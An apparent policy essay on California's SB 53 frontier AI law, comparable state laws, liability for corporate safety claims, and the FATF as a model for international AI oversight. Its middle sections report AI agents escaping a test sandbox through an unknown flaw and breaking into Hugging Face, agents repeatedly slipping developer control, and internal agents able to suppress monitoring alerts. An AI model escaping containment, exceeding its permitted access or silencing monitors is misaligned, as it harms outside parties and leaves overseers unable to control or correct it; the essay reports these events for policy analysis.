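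The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

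A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the dangers of using models inside the company. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

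California's AI safety law requires a company's framework to describe its approach to using outside assessors. A company that uses them only when it sees fit could meet this requirement by saying so. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* overstates the requirement when it says the frameworks must include independent assessments.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It can redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

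Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot request these reports under the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office will publish an anonymised yearly summary instead.

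Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement, or breaking its own framework. A false statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

The attorney general will often need an insider's help to discover a breach, but SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer without those responsibilities would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

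One clause of SB 53 could also make nonbinding federal guidance enforceable in California. The Office may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if its requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but if it makes that choice and fails to comply, it violates SB 53.

### What the legislature left to the company

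In SB 53, California legislators required large developers to keep their safety promises but let them decide what to promise. According to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version would have required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators dropped both requirements. Other late changes limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

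This kind of lobbying is at least visible, because anyone can compare versions of the bill to see what was cut and look up how a senator voted.

Supporters think the law is better for being narrow. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment, so legislators can base rules on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

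### A policy weakened before release

The figures in this example are invented. A large developer promises in its published framework not to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge unless the model's filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests in tests. On May 1 its testers report 96 percent. Fixing the filter would delay the June 1 release by six weeks, at a cost of $20 million a week.

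If the company releases the model anyway, it breaks its framework and risks a penalty of $1 million. The delay would have cost 6 × $20 million, or $120 million. The attorney general would have to prove 120 separate violations for the penalties to match the savings, and the statute does not specify how to count violations.

It would be easier for the company to lower the threshold to 95 percent on May 20 and then release the model on June 1. Under SB 53, it would have 30 days to publish the changed framework and a justification, so the public may not see either until June 19, 18 days after the release. The attorney general could argue that the old promise applied until the company published the new one, but the statute contains no such rule, and the 30-day period suggests that legislators expected some changes to take effect before publication.

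| What the company does | Does SB 53 forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Releases the model at 96 percent while its framework still requires 99 | Yes |
| Lowers the threshold to 95 percent before the release | No |
| Hides the new threshold for more than 30 days | Yes, if the change is material |
| Claims 99 percent when its managers know the figure is 96 | Yes |
| Publishes a feeble justification | Probably not, since the law sets no standard for one |
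| Promises only "appropriate" filters in next year's framework | Probably not |

The company still has something to lose, because its customers, insurers and competitors will read the justification, and its June 1 transparency report has to summarise how it followed the framework. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient", as modelrepublic recalls in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. SB 53 forces companies to discard them openly, which may deter some.

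### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's SB 53, and they removed the ban. Developers in New York must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million.

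The RAISE Act also provides for an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. New York set up an enforcement unit in November 2026, before the act's start date of January 1, 2027. Specialist staff could matter more than the larger fines, because someone has to read the frameworks closely enough to notice a breach.

Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, as the other two state laws do. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), all three states define the term identically. Companies therefore have only one definition to learn, but any gap in California's wording is also in the other two laws.

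CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. If Congress or the courts override these state laws, the frameworks will be voluntary again in those states.

### The case for "trust but verify"

The fullest defence of California's approach is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and a dozen co-writers, cited here as Ziosi and colleagues (2026). It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, a serious accident may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose how these perform,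 while public bodies check the claims.

Ziosi and colleagues call the law a first step and say California still needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, a way to make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents, and an answer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI would fully automate the research that produces its successors. The state also has to decide how detailed a framework should be. One of the paper's writers has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

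Checking compliance is the weaker half of the scheme. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, and they call for independent auditors.

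California has begun to create laws that hold companies to their own safety policies. SB 813, a 2026 law, lets the state accredit independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to hire these assessors or auditors. If a developer does, and is later sued over harm caused by its AI, the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability.

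### The first disputes

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high, and the group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

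#### The Hugging Face break-in

The next, more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. Arnold and Llerena describe how OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents found an unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently looking for information that would help them in the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

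OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report this incident. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, at a minimum bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth requires the model to use deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have met the earlier conditions, although it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. But Arnold and Llerena doubt that an attack with limited financial damage demonstrated that level of risk.

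Even a mandatory report would have revealed little. Companies use the state's form to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected or revealing events before anyone is harmed, and would give agencies the power to investigate and to refine the definition of a reportable event. They also want states to share what they learn about models in internal use. California's law expressly allows officials to send incident reports to the federal government, but has no such provision for companies' summaries of the risks from internal use.

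Under SB 53, the duty to follow a published framework is separate from the duty to report incidents. Because frameworks must cover internal use, a company could violate the law during a test even if the resulting incident was not reportable.

#### The lawsuits

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's law against unfair business practices. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They face an early hurdle because, since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that the unfair practice cost them money or property.

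California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes on its first page. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The other statute lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is roughly a condition that endangers or interferes with a whole community.

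The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. Bonta, who still has to prove these allegations, wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

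An internal policy may not be the published framework that SB 53 makes binding, but a company's breach of it could still help to show that a public assurance was false. The two older statutes also have the advantage of letting a judge order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines.

Florida's attorney general had already brought a wider set of claims, suing OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1 for deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, including children. The state accuses OpenAI of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation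 State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. By November at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT.

### How a standard becomes evidence of reasonable care

Negligence claims give voluntary norms legal weight even where no statute mentions them. An injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and caused the injury. A published norm can be used as evidence on the second point, the standard of care. The plaintiff's expert tells the jury what the norm recommends, the defendant explains why it did something else, and the jury decides whether the defendant acted reasonably.

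In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), one of the cases that Fryc cites, a South Carolina appeals court held that industry standards are relevant to what counts as reasonable care whether or not the defendant agreed to them. A nine-year-old girl had broken her leg on a school's monkey bars. The trial judge kept the national playground safety guidelines from the jury because the school district had never adopted them, and the appeals court ordered a new trial.

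An AI developer could face the same argument over a testing standard it had declined to follow. A more precise norm would help the plaintiff more, because an expert can easily show that a company skipped a specified test but could show much less using NIST's open-ended framework.

A breach of SB 53 might do more to establish negligence, because California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. No reported decision applies that presumption to SB 53.

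Courts in product liability cases usually decide whether the product was defective, not whether its maker was careless. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against a chatbot company after her son's suicide. Most states let juries hear whether a product met industry standards, but Pennsylvania does not. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2021), an appeals court there upheld a verdict over a collapsed scaffold although the jury had not heard that the scaffold met those standards.

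#### Why compliance is seldom a full defence

A company can be negligent even when it follows its industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the federal appeals court in New York still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what care requires.

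A company may also know more than the committee that wrote the standard. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), the Tennessee Supreme Court upheld punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, over a minivan seat that collapsed backwards and killed a baby. The seat met the applicable standards, but the company knew of the danger and had not warned buyers. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its system passed every recognised test while its own researchers reported a serious flaw.

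Under the decisions, following a widely adopted standard helps a defendant, particularly against punitive damages, but a jury can still find that the standard required too little. Fryc goes further than the decisions support in writing that following such standards "can prove dispositive" in most strict liability cases about AI. A company that wants firmer protection needs a statutory safe harbour like the one in Texas.

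### When a safety claim is misleading

A company can also be liable for describing its safety work falsely. The FTC and state attorneys general can sue over statements that mislead consumers about something important to them. This is how American companies' privacy policies first gained legal force. Few websites had to publish one in 1998, but the FTC accused the web-hosting company GeoCities of deception for allegedly breaking the promises in its policy, and obtained a settlement.

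A company can be liable for misleading statements about its own conduct, even if they don't describe a product. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a California resident sued over Nike's public claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's Supreme Court held that these claims were commercial speech, so Nike could be liable if they were false or misleading. A developer's blog post about its testing procedures could fall under the same rule.

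Investors need to prove more. In a federal securities fraud case, they must show that the company made a false statement of fact that mattered to investors, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that the investors relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The law also covers sales of private companies' shares.

Two shareholder suits show how much it matters whether a company has made claims that can be checked or has mostly expressed good intentions. Massey Energy had published improving accident figures and called itself a safety leader before an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in 2010. A judge let the shareholders' suit proceed, and it settled for $265 million. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, who had publicly championed the company's ethics code, resigned for breaking it. A federal appeals court dismissed their case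 in 2017 because the code was "inherently aspirational".

### Does this punish candour?

A developer's lawyer could conclude from those two cases that the company should keep its promises vague, because only specific ones can lead to a lawsuit. Law firms already give similar advice. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) tells companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress and state officials.

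A company that discloses dangers runs a similar risk, because it gives its opponents more to quote than a competitor that investigates or publishes less would. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and the nonprofits quote executives' warnings.

Defenders of these laws can reply that a large developer cannot stay silent under SB 53, because it must address all ten subjects, and that the good-faith exception protects a company that was honestly and reasonably mistaken. Some courts also refuse to use a company's high standards against it. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors that Wal-Mart's employee manual showed what the company itself regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may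 choose to be more careful than the law requires and that judges should not discourage that extra care. For incident reports, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some of them, so that a company does not suffer for finding its own faults.

These replies deal better with honest disclosure than with vague promises. SB 53 requires a company to write about its thresholds but sets no standard for how precise they must be, and OpenAI's answer to the Midas Project shows that ambiguity can be useful to a company. Removing "in specific detail" from the bill made this problem worse. A legislature could restore the phrase or set a minimum that applies to every company, however it words its policy.

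California may try the second course. On November 18 the state published recommendations under which "the state, not companies themselves" would set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the earlier criticism that governments leave political choices about AI to private bodies, was one of the four outside advisers. The recommendations would reverse the central bargain of SB 53, and most of them would need a new statute. That statute would ordinarily take effect the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of the legislature agree to treat it as urgent.

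## The Financial Action Task Force as a model of international pressure

California can make developers follow their own safety policies, but it cannot make other countries pass similar laws. Governments that want common rules usually negotiate a treaty, which takes years and binds only the countries that join. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has led most of the world's governments to adopt similar laws without a treaty. It sets standards against money laundering (disguising the profits of crime) and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Several researchers have proposed a similar body for AI.

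The G7 countries created the FATF in 1989, together with the European Commission and eight other countries, including Australia and Switzerland. In 1990 it published 40 recommendations, which it has revised several times. They include making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the recommendations, although the FATF cannot fine a government or overrule its courts. Most of them committed through nine regional bodies and have no seat in the FATF.

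### From grades to a public list

A country that joins the FATF or a regional body agrees to mutual evaluation. Experts, mostly from other governments, review its laws and visit the country to see whether the laws work. The current round runs on a six-year cycle, according to FATF (2022). Under the October 2024 version of its procedures, the FATF also reviews countries that have joined none of these bodies or that hold back their results. It amended the procedures again in June 2026.

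The evaluators grade the country on each of the 40 recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant, mainly by reading its laws. They also grade it on 11 outcomes, such as whether criminals actually lose their profits, from high to low effectiveness. Under the 2024 procedures, a country goes to a review group if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It is only partially compliant or non-compliant on at least 15 recommendations.
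- It has one of those two grades on at least three of six central recommendations, which include customer checks and reports of suspicious payments.
- It has a low or moderate grade on at least nine outcomes, with at least two of them low.
- It has a low grade on at least six outcomes.

The group prioritizes FATF members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits).

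The FATF's public description of its relief for the poorest countries differs from its procedures. FATF (2024) said that a country on the UN's list of least developed countries would not be prioritized for review unless the FATF agreed that it posed a significant risk. Under the procedures, a listed country above the $10 billion line avoids priority only if the group agrees that it does *not* pose a significant risk. Because the group decides by consensus, a few objecting governments could keep a poor country under review.

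The country usually has 12 months to fix its problems. If it does not, the FATF draws up an action plan, asks the government for a high-level political commitment, and names the country on a public list known as the grey list. If the government refuses to commit or makes too little progress, the FATF can ask all countries to have their banks apply extra checks. It can later call for countermeasures, such as limits on doing business with the country. Countries at either stage are on the blacklist. To leave the process, a country must complete its plan and host at least five reviewers, usually for two days.

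On October 30, 2026, the FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list and kept Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on its blacklist, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reported that the FATF also put Vietnam on notice for slow reform.

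### How banks and national laws give the lists force

Any effect the grey list has comes through correspondent banking, as the list itself prohibits nothing. A bank in Johannesburg that wants to pay a supplier in dollars normally needs an account with a large bank that has access to the American payment system. The large bank risks heavy fines if criminal money passes through that account. When the FATF lists South Africa, the large bank may ask more questions, raise its fees or close the account. Relatively few banks offer these accounts, so their caution can affect a whole economy.

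National authorities add to the pressure. After the October meeting, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau told American institutions that they should consider the FATF's position when they review their policies. British law goes further. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that regulated firms must apply enhanced checks to customers established in any country on the FATF's blacklist, and tells firms to consult the list directly. Until June 30, 2026, the duty also covered grey-listed countries. Because this is a dynamic reference, the legal duties of British firms change when the FATF changes its blacklist, without a vote in Parliament. The British government does at least take part in the FATF's decisions, unlike the governments of most listed countries.

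### A South African statute

South Africa is an FATF member. Evaluators assessed it in 2019 and published their report in October 2021. They found deficiencies in its compliance with 20 of the 40 recommendations, which was enough to trigger a review under that round's rules.

The cabinet waited more than ten months before it sent Parliament the main bill, on August 29, 2022. The bill amended laws on companies, trusts and nonprofits, among others, so that officials could find out who really owned or controlled them. The government told the committees to pass it by November to meet an FATF deadline, which Daily Maverick (2022), a South African news site, called a "fantastical timeframe". Daily Maverick reported that the finance committee blamed the executive for causing the problem by tabling the bill late.

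Legislators still changed the bill, dropping a requirement that every nonprofit organisation register with the state. Daily Maverick's *Avoiding Greylisting* (2022) described this change as a win for civil society. The National Assembly passed the bill on November 22, 85 days after the cabinet tabled it, and it became Act 22 of 2022. Parliament of South Africa's *Parliament Approves Several Bills* (2022) gave its purpose as compliance with the FATF's standards.

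The FATF put South Africa on the grey list on February 24, 2023, as National Treasury's *Treasury on listing of South Africa by the Financial Action Task Force* (2023) announced. The country had passed laws, but it still had to show that it was using them. By October 2024 it was compliant or largely compliant with 37 of the 40 recommendations, according to National Treasury (2024). It left the list in October 2025, and the results of its next evaluation are due in October 2027, according to Acts Online's *South Africa Exits FATF Grey List Following AML/CFT Improvements* (2025).

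South Africa's elected legislators debated, amended and passed this rule, which is more than the British rule requires when the blacklist changes. But they had less than three months to consider it, and the penalty for refusing would have come from the FATF, which South African voters cannot remove. The cabinet is partly to blame for the short time, because it used most of what the FATF had allowed.

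### What a listing costs

The largest estimate comes from two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They had to separate the effect of the listing from everything else that moves money across borders, such as American interest rates or a country's credit rating. Their basic equation was:

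capital inflow = α × listed + controls + country effect + error

Here "listed" equals 1 in the quarters around a grey-listing and 0 otherwise, so α is the effect they wanted to measure. They had 2,842 possible controls, too many for an ordinary regression, so they used lasso, a machine learning technique that penalises complexity and discards variables that add little. They ran it once to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows, and again to find those that best predicted a listing. Then they ran an ordinary regression that controlled for every variable selected in either round. This reduces the danger of missing a factor, such as a banking crisis, that both deters investors and makes a listing more likely.

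Grey-listing cut capital inflows by an estimated 7.6 percent of GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Both inflows and GDP were measured quarterly, so a country that produces $10 billion a quarter would receive about $760 million less in an average quarter of the period studied.

That period ran from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after, so the estimate could include the effects of other bad news. When Kida and Paetzold narrowed the period to one quarter on each side, the estimate fell to 4.8 percent. Listings made up only about 0.7 percent of their observations. The result held up when they rebalanced the sample, but it still depends on a small number of episodes.

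Later work at the Inter-American Development Bank found a much smaller effect. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million for the same imaginary country. Because banks may react while an evaluation is still under way, they also looked for a sudden break at the date of publication, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the loss came back, perhaps because banks that have closed accounts are slow to reopen them.

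Other researchers doubt that listing has a general effect. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that it reduced cross-border bank deposits and similar liabilities, but missing data had cut the number of listed countries in the analysis from 47 to 10. In *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) restored all 47, which required dropping the control variables, and the effect disappeared. Their test therefore shows only the lack of a simple correlation and cannot rule out harm to particular countries. In *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, Nershi (2024) compared each blacklisted country with a weighted average of similar countries and found lower GDP per person in a third of the blacklisted ones. In *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting*, Morris, Howell and de Koker (2024) thought their results should give the FATF's supporters "some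 comfort" about unintended harm, but said that causation needed more study.

Listing probably reduces inflows somewhat, mostly in countries that depend on foreign finance, and 7.6 percent is probably too high for a typical case. Governments act before economists agree on the effect. South African legislators hurried because they expected a listing to hurt, and they would have hurried even if that expectation had been wrong.

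### Laws passed and crime reduced

None of these estimates measures crime. Lagarda and Verastegui say their findings concern pressure on formal finance and do not show that money laundering fell. South Africa quickly improved its grades on the recommendations, but those grades mostly reflect the laws it has passed.

Effectiveness is much harder to achieve. AML Intelligence, a trade publication, reports that only 43 percent of FATF members reached a high or substantial level of effectiveness in the last completed round, compared with just 14 percent of countries in regional bodies. These grades reflect evaluators' judgement of a system, since nobody can observe how much money criminals launder.

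Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) note that there is little evidence on whether anti-laundering rules reduce crime. They cite estimates that authorities intercept, seize or confiscate between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of illicit funds. Those figures leave out deterrence, because nobody can count the crimes people decided not to commit. So the FATF has a good record of getting laws passed, but it is unproven whether those laws reduce the harm they address.

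### Who answers for the FATF

The FATF's members make decisions in a plenary that meets in private. The FATF publishes its evaluations and lists, but not a record of who argued for what. A country under review can comment on the drafts and explain itself to the other governments, but it has no independent body to appeal to. A local bank or charity harmed by a listing gets no hearing.

The FATF's members first published a list of uncooperative countries in 2000. Over two years, they named 23 countries and territories, many of which had played no part in writing the standards. The IMF and the World Bank strongly criticised the process, and by 2006 the FATF had removed every name and suspended the process. The current lists are based on evaluations that countries have agreed to undergo, which is fairer. But most of those countries agreed through a regional body and have no vote of their own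 in the plenary that decides whether to list them.

The UN Security Council gave the standards wider authority in 2005, when Resolution 1617 "strongly urge[d]" all UN members to implement the FATF's recommendations. This wording created no legal duty to implement them, but it let officials present the standards of a few dozen governments as those of the whole world.

Critics also say that the FATF is harder on weak countries than on strong ones. Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* objects that the United States and Switzerland are among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy but have never been listed. Secrecy is only part of what the FATF grades, and it has listed its own members Turkey and South Africa. But the imbalance is real, and even IFC Review's *A United Front*, which defends the FATF, admits that over a third of the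 least developed countries have been on the grey list. The FATF expected its 2024 changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the current round.

### Recommendation 8 and the charities

The clearest harm has been to nonprofit organisations. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FATF added what is now Recommendation 8, in which it described nonprofits as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists and asked governments to review their nonprofit laws. Some governments responded with registration rules, audits and limits on foreign funding that covered every charity, whatever its risk. Some banks delayed charities' payments or closed their accounts. A government hostile to its critics could present new restrictions as an international obligation.

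Nonprofits organised and lobbied for a change. The FATF held a public consultation in April 2016, and that June it revised Recommendation 8, removing the claim that the whole sector was particularly vulnerable and telling countries to match their measures to the risk. The harm continued, and in 2021 the FATF began to study the unintended consequences of its standards. It amended Recommendation 8 again in November 2023. FATF (2023) acknowledged that countries had applied disproportionate measures and that "serious issues remained" after the FATF's earlier attempts to clarify the text.

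Recommendation 8 now applies only to organisations that fit the FATF's definition, and requires "focused, proportionate and risk-based measures". Governments do not have to make charities check their donors the way banks check their customers. The FATF also published *Best Practices on Combating the Abuse of Non-Profit Organisations*, its first such paper to include examples of bad practice. In *Revision of FATF Recommendation 8 reflects asks of non-profit and philanthropy sector*, Philea, an association of European foundations, welcomed the result.

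So the FATF can correct itself, but it took 15 years to withdraw the most damaging claim and another seven to deal with the consequences. Changing the text does not repeal the national laws that the old text inspired or remove the pressure to produce results. *PH exits FATF grey list*, by the Philippine advocacy group IBON, cites a report by lawyers and activists that terrorism-financing cases in the Philippines rose from 14 in 2023 to 66 in 2024, and says that prosecutors used the law against people with no proven link to terrorism. The Philippines was then on the grey list, and its action plan called for more terrorism-financing investigations and prosecutions. Some of the cases may have been sound, but a government that has to show a rising number of prosecutions has a reason to bring weak ones.

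South Africa's Parliament removed a similar threat to nonprofits within weeks. If national legislators have time to read the bill, they can prevent this kind of damage much faster than the FATF can repair it.

### Coercion or persuasion

The FATF says its lists help the countries on them. It says that experts from the region and beyond show a listed country where to spend its limited resources, and that poor countries gain most because illicit finance drains money from their schools and hospitals. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026) similarly describes the evaluations as designed to be "rigorous, technical, and apolitical". This is a reasonable defence of the FATF's aims, but it does not address why a country should have to accept help from a body in which it has no vote.

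Scholars disagree about why governments comply. Daniel Drezner argued that the United States and the EU coerced others into adopting the standards, while Morse argued that governments comply mainly because they fear losing investors. Others describe something closer to teaching. Rainer Hülsse argued that the FATF first had to persuade officials that money laundering was an important problem. Mark Nance found that it had more influence when it focused on spreading knowledge than when it focused on enforcement. Jason Sharman's view combines elements of both. He argued that a listing marks a country as a bad actor, and that local businesses that fear the cost then press their government for reform.

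South Africa's experience fits more than one of these accounts. A threat explains the 85 days, but the country's treasury wanted many of the changes for its own reasons, after years of high-level corruption at home. Case-Ruchala and Nance also point out that the FATF relied on peer review for most of its first decade and that its members could not even agree on a list of countries with good systems.

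### What would carry over to AI

In August 2023 Robert Trager and eleven co-authors adapted the model to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. A country would be certified if its laws and regulators met agreed standards for overseeing AI developers. Countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also ban exports of specialised AI chips to those countries, and a country might have to adopt both bans to be certified.

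This would be harsher than the FATF's grey list, which does not require governments to ban anything. It would also be harder to enforce for imports, because a customs officer can see where a machine was built but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Chips are easier to control because few companies can make the most advanced ones.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar body that would set standards, help countries meet them and possibly monitor compliance, citing the FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping as precedents. It raises the possibility that badly governed countries would lose access to powerful AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that cloud providers could fill the role of banks by identifying their customers. But a developer with its own data centre doesn't need a cloud provider,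 whereas almost nobody can send dollars abroad without a bank. For reasons like this, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a prediction that several overlapping institutions may emerge instead of one.

The G7 has already taken a first step. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire on subjects including how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD posts the answers online. About 20 organisations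 took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nobody grades the answers or checks them against the companies' conduct, and a company that declines to report faces no penalty.

| Part of the system | Money laundering | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared norms | The 40 recommendations | The Hiroshima code and international standards |
| Reporting | Governments answer to evaluators | Some companies answer a questionnaire |
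| Graded evaluation | Experts grade each country's laws and results | None |
| Public listing | Grey list and blacklist | None |
| Choke point | Correspondent banks | None tied to an international standard; chips and cloud services are candidates |

On the scale from advice to legal duty, the Hiroshima code is therefore an expectation at most. Individual governments can apply pressure, for example through American export controls and the EU's conditions for market access, but they use these to enforce their own laws and policies, not a grade that other countries helped decide.

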